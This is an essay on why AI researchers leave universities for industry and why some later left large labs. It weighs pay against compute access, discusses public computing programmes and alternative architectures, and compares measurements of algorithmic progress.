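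More recent figures on doctorates appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI. They cover people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

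The shares leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. Including them lowers the 2024 figure to 63%.

Stanford HAI concludes that these numbers cast doubt on the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. They show that companies stopped taking a growing share of new graduates. But companies hired slightly more new graduates in 2024 than in 2022, and the figures don't cover professors who leave. They also group all academic jobs together, so some of the increase may be in temporary posts. Companies' lead in building models has not shrunk much, if at all. They made over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count.

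### Following 42,000 researchers through employment records

People who join companies often stop publishing, so studies that follow researchers through their papers can lose track of them. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by linking papers to US Census Bureau employment records, tracking 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

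They started from a database that lists each paper's authors and their institutions. For each author, they searched government records for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they looked for the one who had been on the institution's payroll within two years of publication. They identified the person behind 63% of the author entries in this way. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published most in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision.

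The sample therefore leaves out engineers who never published. "Industry" here covers everyone whose main job was outside a university or business school, including people in hospitals.

The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Nearly half already worked there a decade before AlexNet, when few experiments needed a company's computers. Industry's share of AI papers grew much less, from 27% to 32%.

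Pay changed most at the top. This table shows yearly earnings at the threshold for the best-paid 1%, in 2015 dollars:

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

The difference grew fivefold, while among scientists in all fields it grew by 75%. The figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so the real difference was probably larger.

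Most researchers earn far less than this. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, so the percentage gap for a professor considering leaving would usually have been smaller than these figures suggest.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry up to five years later.

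Akcigit and colleagues studied how moving to industry changed researchers' work by comparing people who left a university for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison removes the effects of changing jobs itself. They had also followed similar paths in the years before they moved.

Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group. This estimate comes from a coefficient of −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, which means that output is multiplied by e^−1.04, or about 0.35. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, and their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. They earned 63% more than the comparison group, whereas scientists in all fields gained 23% from the same kind of move.

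Researchers who move to companies may publish fewer papers without doing less research, because companies keep some of their results secret. But leaving a university is still a substantial loss for researchers who want other people to read and build on their work.

### How much compute academics have

Compute is unevenly distributed among researchers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports how many GPUs 229 natural language processing researchers could use. About 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Respondents at large companies had more than those at universities or small companies.

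*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting machines, and 41% could not run one experiment across several machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's compute at three out of five or lower. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

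The group then estimated how long such equipment would take to train several published models, by timing a few training steps and calculating the total. One of them, Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Four GPUs of a kind common in universities would need 41 days with standard settings, but 18 with the best combination of existing efficiency techniques. Some of these techniques save memory but require extra calculation or communication. They can still speed up training because the freed memory lets each GPU process more examples at once.

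An academic can therefore train a small language model from scratch. Even running at full speed for all 18 days, the four chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Training a version of Pythia with seven billion parameters on the same machine would take 170 days.

Companies are also adding compute faster. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), capacity grows by about 18% a year at US universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity would grow 2.3-fold in five years and industry capacity 18-fold. The University of Utah's largest AI hardware upgrade cost $2.15 million and provided 80 GPUs for researchers across the campus. OpenAI already had 600 GPUs in 2017, though they were much slower.

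### Did they leave for pay or for compute?

If researchers mostly leave for higher pay, their moves should look different from those of people who want larger machines:

| | Moving for pay | Moving for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who leaves | People whom companies would pay much more, whatever they study | People whose experiments need the most compute |
| When | After companies raise their pay | After the most useful experiments outgrow university machines |
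| Where they go | Any firm that pays well, including banks and hedge funds | Only firms with very large clusters |

The timing does little to show whether researchers left for pay or for compute, because the two rose together. Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, when Google and the Toronto group were showing what large networks could do. The two causes are also connected. If a large cluster makes a good researcher more productive, its owner can afford to pay that researcher more, so compute may be an indirect cause even when someone leaves purely for the salary.

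Where academics went fits the compute explanation somewhat better. After the transformer appeared in 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues think large firms benefited because the transformer let them make good use of their data and computers.

However, large firms can usually pay more too, and the categories don't reliably show which firms have compute. A firm counted as long-established if it was at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so some of the rise may come from Google changing category. But moves to the other group would then have fallen unless other young firms hired more. Facebook and OpenAI were still in that group in 2021 because they were too young.

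The youngest researchers who left universities went mostly to technical services and information companies. Finance also pays well, so this is slight evidence that pay wasn't their only motive. It doesn't show that they moved for computing power, because many companies in those sectors don't have large computing clusters.

The employment records don't show how much compute each researcher needs, so they can't be used for the most useful test, which is whether people who need more compute are more likely to leave. Other work on who leaves doesn't settle the question either. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans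 with average citations. That could be because companies would pay such researchers well, but it could also be because they have the most ideas to try on a large cluster.

Data could also attract researchers to companies. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists both data and compute among private companies' advantages. The employment records do not measure access to data either.

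*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US AI researchers by CSET, a Georgetown University centre. About 90% said that talent had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, according to CSET's summary.

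The people who used the most compute worried more than others about getting enough of it, and were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving academia. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub (*Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, 2024) that academics with little compute had already chosen subfields and projects that didn't need much.

This makes the general lack of concern less reassuring. Academics who would leave over compute may have done so before the survey, and those who stayed may have stopped considering experiments they could not run. The survey also took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 researchers on its contact lists answered.

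Many researchers choose jobs for other reasons. In a 2019 CSET survey of people with AI doctorates, between 64% and 70% rated each of four factors as extremely important: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research. Academia has also become less secure. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that barely half of the young US scientists surveyed across all fields expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier.

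Pay is the better-supported explanation for the move across the profession as a whole, because the rise in pay is well documented and large enough to matter to almost anyone. Access to compute probably matters a great deal to the smaller group who want to train large models. Many of the best-known researchers who moved belong to that group, which may be why compute seems a more common motive than it is.

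### Compute as part of a job offer

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers from its competitors. Some of its offers were reportedly worth seven or eight figures, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Schneier and Sanders mention a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up.

Meta also advertised its computing power. In a public post that July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised that the company's new superintelligence laboratory would have by far the most compute per researcher. He told The Information the same month that recruits were asking to manage as few people and have as many GPUs as possible.

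Zuckerberg had reason to make the laboratory sound devoted to research rather than money. Meta was buying the machines anyway, so promising compute added little expense. Still, he presumably expected the promise to appeal to the people he wanted to hire. Meta offered them both pay and compute, so their acceptance doesn't show which mattered more.

Compute per researcher is also an imperfect measure. Suppose one laboratory has 100,000 GPUs and 1,000 researchers, and another has 20,000 GPUs and 50 researchers. The second has 400 GPUs per person, four times as many as the first, and may be better for trying many ideas. But only the first can run an experiment on 50,000 GPUs. In either laboratory, one large training run could use most of the cluster and leave individuals with far less than the average.

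Universities are under pressure to make similar offers. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) describes job candidates who ask what computing a university has, and administrators who have no good answer. The article presents this exchange as typical but doesn't count how often it happened in real interviews. The magazine's readers also have a reason to like the argument, since they include the people who run campus computing.

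### Reasons to stay in a university

Much AI research needs little compute. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, 43% of researchers said they had not rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years. One respondent chose projects that did not depend on compute, saying "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". More than half of respondents strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive progress in the next decade, while 40% strongly agreed that more compute would. For the previous decade, 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had driven progress, and 59% that more compute had.

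A university may also be a good place to find out why a method works. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 system that learned to match pictures with captions. People first credited much of its success to its training objective, but more controlled experiments two years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A company that already has a working product may have little reason to run such experiments. But many of them require training models from scratch, and doing that for large models takes more than the four GPUs a typical academic has.

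According to Schneier and Sanders, researchers will take industrial jobs that allow publication at salaries about 20% lower than those of similar jobs that forbid it. By that measure, a researcher would want about 25% more pay to give up publishing (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The average pay rise for moving to industry is well above that, which may help explain why people leave universities even though they value publishing.

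Schneier and Sanders also argue that academics can criticise companies and pursue questions that earn no profit. This independence is particularly useful for checking companies' claims about their own systems. But Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model and compare the two, which takes resources. Companies also increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets, as Stanford HAI notes, so independent academics may have little to examine.

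Some academics keep their university posts while also working for companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Working for a company can give a professor access to its computers, but it weakens the independence that is one of the main reasons to stay at a university. Universities also depend on governments, and Schneier and Sanders point out that US universities have lost large amounts of federal funding and faced threats of investigation.

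Ahmed worries that if too many researchers leave, too few will remain to train the next generation. Universities may be short of teaching capacity in AI, but CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* found little evidence that companies hiring academics is the main cause.

### What public computing programmes provide

Governments have tried to give academics some of the compute that companies have. The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers can apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers and for cloud computing, datasets and models that agencies and companies contribute.

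Gelles and colleagues report that proposals for the full programme came to $2.25 billion. That would pay for only four or five frontier training runs, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at $500 million each, or for more than 26,000 of the four-GPU machines in the Pythia example, at $85,000 each. Such a programme can fund modest experiments by thousands of academics, but it can't keep even one university team at the frontier for long.

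When Gelles and her colleagues asked researchers what the government should provide, 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff, with more than one choice allowed. Many preferred money because they could spend it on whatever their project lacked, and some doubted that the government would keep its machines up to date. Ahmed and his colleagues report that academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and that the platform could meet only 20% of it in recent years.

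Switzerland has concentrated its resources more. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, its universities share about 10,000 high-end GPUs. Researchers at the country's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre have built Apertus, a language model whose parameters, training data and development process are public. Its developers wanted a model that industry and public administration could trust, that respected the licences on its training data and that worked in local languages. They did not try to match the largest companies.

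Gelles and her colleagues warn that a national programme of public compute could also widen the gap between academics who already use a lot of compute and everyone else, because the heavy users would be the most eager to apply.

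## Researchers who left because they thought scale was not enough

Between 2024 and 2026, John Langford left Microsoft, Yann LeCun left Meta, and Ilya Sutskever and Jerry Tworek left OpenAI. These companies owned some of the largest computing clusters in the world, but all four researchers have argued that enlarging current models will not be enough. They disagree about what is missing, and only LeCun thinks that large language models are the wrong thing to build on.

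### Langford and the end of AI Frontiers

Langford was a founding member of Microsoft Research's New York laboratory. His blog post of 6 November, *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026), explained why he had left the company.

After the release of ChatGPT, Langford decided that a researcher working alone could no longer make a convincing case for a new idea. Other groups moved too fast, and one person could not build the strong conventional models that a new method has to beat. He and several colleagues organised AI Frontiers, a laboratory inside Microsoft Research that grew to about 50 people. Microsoft Research (2024) dates its founding to October 2023. Much of the group worked on AI agents, while Langford and others in New York looked for better ways to design and train models. He recalls that a lack of compute often severely limited their work.

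In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the start-up Inflection. Langford describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". People in such an organisation spend most of their time collecting and refining data. He writes that he could not get new methods used there, or even seriously considered.

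Langford agrees that bigger models make better predictions, and that a business can forecast the returns from scaling far more easily than the returns from research. But he objects that Microsoft AI responded to a difficult trade-off between size and innovation by giving up innovation altogether.

Microsoft does not appear to have answered Langford publicly. The closest it has come is a statement on a laboratory web page, updated on 14 September, that AI Frontiers had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there (EconoTimes, 2026, *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities*). A few days before the move, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, had described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency, with Microsoft building its own frontier models (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). A company hurrying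 to catch up has a reason to concentrate on methods it knows will work, and a small group with other plans could see that as hostility to research.

The reorganisation also helped drive Langford out. He writes that Microsoft moved the group without its consent and that the new division "just did not really want us". He considered returning to Microsoft Research, but feared that his work would never reach a product and that another reorganisation might follow. His belief in research explains why he disliked the new division, but he might have stayed at Microsoft if it had left his group alone.

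### What one better design might save

Langford's main example of a return to research is a design he helped develop. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limitation in how language models produce text.

A transformer passes each token up through a stack of layers. The top layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which the model uses to choose the next token. An ordinary transformer then discards the list and feeds only the chosen token back into the bottom layer. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the choice carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). The model keeps some of its earlier calculations, but each layer can use only those from the layers below it, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the chosen token.

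The full-bandwidth transformer also feeds back the list. If h is the top layer's list and e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, the next input is

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers set by training. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of h gets through. This increases the computation for each new token by less than 1%.

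The new design is harder to train than an ordinary transformer, which can process every word of a training passage at once because the text is already known. In the new design, each input depends on the top layer's result for the previous word, so exact training would have to go through the passage one word at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole passage through the network several times, each time using the top-layer results of the previous run, shifted along by one word.

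To save compute, they use ordinary training, with one run, for the first 75%. In their lower-compute schedule, the next 22% uses two runs and the last 3% uses three. The average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 runs, so training takes about 1.28 times the usual compute. Without the last 3%, the model became unstable when it fed its results back more times than it had in training.

The group tested the design on models with a billion parameters. These are scores after a final stage of training on following instructions, with the new model reading each question twice:

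| | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1 | 1.28 | 2.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3% | 41.7% | 41.9% |

The new design beat an ordinary model trained on the same text in all four tests, and in two of them it also beat one trained on 2.5 times as much text. Wang and colleagues conclude that, overall, it matches or approaches ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. By that measure it saves more text than training compute, and the compute saving is small because the design takes 1.28 to 1.5 times the compute to train.

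Langford's claim that such a design might match a model twice its size comes from a different experiment. *Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports that a similar design outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters and did particularly well in reasoning and mathematics. Langford's figure is the low end of that range.

A model with half the parameters needs roughly half the arithmetic for each token, so if it performed as well as the larger model, it would cost about half as much to run. Training costs would fall less if the smaller model needed extra runs. With Wang's cheaper schedule and the same text, training would cost 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 times as much, a saving of 36%. Langford writes of halving both costs, which is a little optimistic on these numbers.

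The benefit could also change with size, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. By the usual approximation, Wang's largest run on the lower-compute schedule used about 6 × 10⁹ × 5.12 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Still, even an uncertain saving of this kind can be worth a lot. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training and running models, and $100 million on a research group. If the group has a 2% chance each year of halving the cost of the models for one year, the expected saving is 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million, which covers the cost of the group. Langford makes the same point about an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

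But a company can also use ideas it did not pay for. Both of these designs are public, so Microsoft could adopt ByteDance's version without employing anyone to invent one. Andrej Karpathy warned OpenAI in 2018 that Google could adopt OpenAI's ideas in the same way. Langford's argument is therefore a stronger case for the industry paying for research than for any one company doing so. A company that relies on copying, though, will get new ideas later than its rivals and will still need people who can tell which published ideas are worth adopting.

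ByteDance's managers have tried to combine scaling with long-term research. Zhu Wenjia, of its AI division Seed, said in December 2026 that scaling compute and data was necessary for reaching the upper limits of intelligence, and that ByteDance was concentrating its resources on it (邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). But in early 2025 Seed had also set up a separate group for long-term research and exempted it from performance reviews. That October a researcher in the group released Ouro, a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Almost a year later, press reports claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. If the reports are right, one of the labs best known for scaling is using the kind of research that Langford wanted Microsoft to do.

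### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 talk he called large language models a dead end.

LeCun's objection begins with data. He has often calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child learns from this how objects move and fall, and nobody writes most of that knowledge down. The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and a byte of video usually contains much less information than a byte of text.

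LeCun also thinks that predicting the next word is the wrong way to learn about the physical world. A model can list every possible next word but not every possible next second of a video, and a program that tries to predict each pixel will waste computation on details such as how leaves move in the wind.

He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene and a later scene into separate lists of numbers. A second network tries to predict the later list from the earlier one and any action that took place in between. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the picture, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict.

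The method fails if the encoder turns every scene into the same list, because the predictions are then perfect but useless. Training must therefore also force the lists to differ. Once this works, a robot can try out several actions in the predictor and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. According to *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026), LeCun calls any system that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" a world model.

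The evidence for JEPA is still thin. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate pictures (雷峰网, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*), but she works for the company. In May, researchers close to LeCun published a theoretical result supporting the approach but also found that current models were brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

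AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, enough for about two frontier training runs at Bengio and colleagues' estimate of $500 million each. The company therefore cannot compete with the largest labs on compute, though it can afford far more compute than a university. LeCun disagrees with the labs about what to train and what data to train it on, but his own method also needs a lot of video and many chips.

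LeCun had criticised language models for years while working at Meta, so his opinion of them does not explain why he left when he did. In the summer of 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work around its new superintelligence laboratory and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of a data-labelling company, in charge. LeCun, who had built up Meta's research laboratory, then had to report to Wang. He did not leave over safety concerns, since he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the risk of human extinction did not worry him.

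Other researchers have moved in the same direction. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, founded World Labs to build models of three-dimensional space. Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate at Brown University after almost eight years of studying language models and started Overworld, which makes video-game worlds that respond to the player. He told O'Brien that fundamental research on language models was over and that "now it's just applications." Unlike LeCun, he seems to have left because the field had succeeded and no longer interested him.

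### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever's views have changed twice. He ranked ideas above hardware in 2016 and large experiments above almost everything in 2017. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but data, which he called "the fossil fuel of AI", was limited to one internet.

A year later, when he said that an age of research had replaced the age of scaling, he also objected that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models resembled the first. Labs write training tasks that look like the tests, so a model can do very well on a test and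 then make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

Sutskever has said little about how Safe Superintelligence is addressing this, and told his interviewer that he was not free to discuss his ideas in detail. He did discuss value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends, as Sutton's temporal difference learning does in backgammon. He suggested that human emotions may do something similar.

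Sutskever does not think this research needs the largest cluster. Other labs use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in research compute is smaller than their budgets suggest. He also pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and the experiments behind the transformer no more than 64. Both are fair examples of ideas that began small, but they mattered so much because people later scaled them up. Sutskever himself expects to need more compute than other researchers would if he has to prove that an idea is the best available. His company's $3 billion and its access to Google's AI chips could provide it.

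Sutskever seems to have left OpenAI over control and safety, and probably not because he doubted scaling. He left in May 2024, six months after he helped remove Sam Altman, who returned within days. When Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence that June, they promised to keep it free of short-term commercial pressure so that they could "scale in peace". He seems to have announced the return to research later.

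### Tworek and models that keep learning

Tworek led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In 2024 he thought enough reinforcement learning might produce AGI in 2025, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an account of an interview with him and his co-founder, Rohan Anil. He left OpenAI in January 2026, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there.

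Tworek's explanation of what went wrong resembles Sutskever's. He says researchers decide what they want a model to do, train it on tasks built for that purpose and test it on similar tasks, so scores rise. Users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody prepared for. When the model fails, the lab collects examples and trains it again. Tworek concludes that the lab, rather than the model, is doing the learning.

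Tworek finds both ways of adapting a finished model inadequate. A user can put new information into the conversation, but space is limited and the model loses the information when the conversation ends. A lab can keep adjusting the parameters, but this takes a lot of data and risks catastrophic forgetting. Sutton shares this complaint but looks to reinforcement learning for a solution, whereas Tworek thinks reinforcement learning is only one of several ways people learn. People learn to kick a ball by trying repeatedly and correcting each attempt, but they may learn mathematics by reading a definition and thinking about it until it makes sense, without a reward or many repetitions.

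Tworek and Anil founded Core Automation to build a model that contains both what it has learned and a procedure for learning more. Training adjusts this procedure, an approach called meta-learning, so that the finished model can learn from a few new examples without losing old skills. Researchers have tried to achieve this for decades, and the founders have not yet shown that they can.

Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, also criticizes the transformer for having at most about a hundred layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can carry out before producing a word. Reasoning models get around this by writing out their thoughts, since each new token allows another pass through the layers. Anil considers this an expensive workaround. ByteDance's repeated layers address the limit directly. Langford's design addresses it only partly, because it lets the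 model carry more information between passes but does not add passes.

In January 2026, The Information reported that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. Neither founder wants to abandon scale. They think the transformer may survive in some form, and Anil insists that a design that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value, however good the theory behind it is.

### Belief, control and money

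Sutskever, Tworek and Langford all want to find a better method and then expect to scale it up. Their view is close to that of Moravec, who wanted faster computers so that people could find out which ideas worked. The plan to scale up also explains why the start-ups raised so much money. If the three researchers had thought compute unimportant, they could have gone to universities, where they would have had more freedom to publish.

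Founders of these companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Investors in a new company want to hear that the established ones have made a mistake, and founders usually own a large share of the new company. Investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. In 2017 he had the opposite incentive, to persuade donors that OpenAI needed more machines.

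The resources these researchers gave up are better evidence of what they believe. Tworek and LeCun left companies with some of the world's largest clusters for new companies that had no such clusters. Neither would have left if he had thought the company with the biggest training run was bound to win. But both also gained control over what to work on, and LeCun and Langford left soon after losing some of that control. A reorganisation seems to have turned an old disagreement into a reason for those two to leave.

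### The sceptics' predictions at the end of 2026

LeCun made the most specific predictions, and several have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, public chatbots could answer questions about such situations. In March 2025 he said on the Big Technology Podcast that scaled-up language models would be enormous memories with good retrieval but could not invent solutions to new problems.

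On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Retrieval cannot explain such proofs, because nobody had written them before.

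The proof also bears on an argument that LeCun used in talks from 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of error per token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. If each of the 17 million lines of Lean contained ten tokens, the chance of getting them all right would be about 10⁻⁷⁴, even with e at one in a million. The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent, and in this kind of work they are not. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again. LeCun could fairly answer that a model with a checker is more than a language model, but he had concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, and adding a checker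 is not a major redesign.

Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote in *updates 20260713* (Artzi, 2026) that he had thought "blind scaling was just a phase", and added, "So far, I am proven wrong."

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a system that was not built for robots, and LeCun's account gives little reason to expect it, but the model still failed 39 times, even in simulation. A mathematical result cannot settle this question, because a proof does not test how a system handles friction, camera input or objects it might drop.

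The proofs also don't answer Tworek's main objection. A model can prove a theorem without changing its parameters, as long as it can keep notes and test its steps. Sutton had already exempted mathematics from his own objection for a similar reason. The proofs don't show whether a model can learn a new job over several months, as an employee does, and labs still collect a model's failures and retrain it. Seed reports a scaling law for agents that learn in realistic environments, which may be an early sign that more can be done with current models than Tworek expects.

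The complaint that good test scores hide unreliable models still has some merit. In other tests in the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. Such a large difference suggests that the problem is not inherent in language models.

Sutskever's predictions are harder to judge. Pretraining has not ended. Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January, and Zhu said that Seed's next model would be significantly larger. But Sutskever set no date, and he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements. The Riemann proof does not refute his claim that scale alone would not transform what AI can do, because Claude had improved through new methods as well as more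 compute. For the same reason, the proof is not evidence against Langford, who never doubted that large models were good. Castricato's view that fundamental research on language models is finished looks weaker, given how much Wang's group and ByteDance gained from changing the design.

Optimists about scaling also made mistakes. When Tworek still expected reinforcement learning to be enough to reach AGI, he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, but it did not.

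François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, has said that OpenAI set back such progress by five to ten years by drawing the field into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This is one of the best-known criticisms, but it cannot be tested, because we would have to know what the same researchers would have found if they had worked on something else. Sutskever's forecast can be checked against a date. In November 2025 he said it would take 5 to 20 years until a system could learn as well as a person, which means some time between 2030 and 2045.

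## What measurements say about compute, data and methods

Sutskever's forecast will take years to check, but researchers can already estimate how much past progress came from compute and how much from better methods. Their estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a method and what size of training run to use when measuring the improvement.

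### Measuring a method by the compute it saves

To estimate progress in methods, researchers fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute newer programs need to reach it. If a 2020 program needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given loss and a 2022 program needs 10¹⁹, methods have improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. They also multiplied a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute that Hernandez and Amodei had found, and concluded that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of that growth. But they suspected that the efficiency gain was 100-fold or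 more for new abilities, which would lower compute's share to 73% or less.

The same approach works for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

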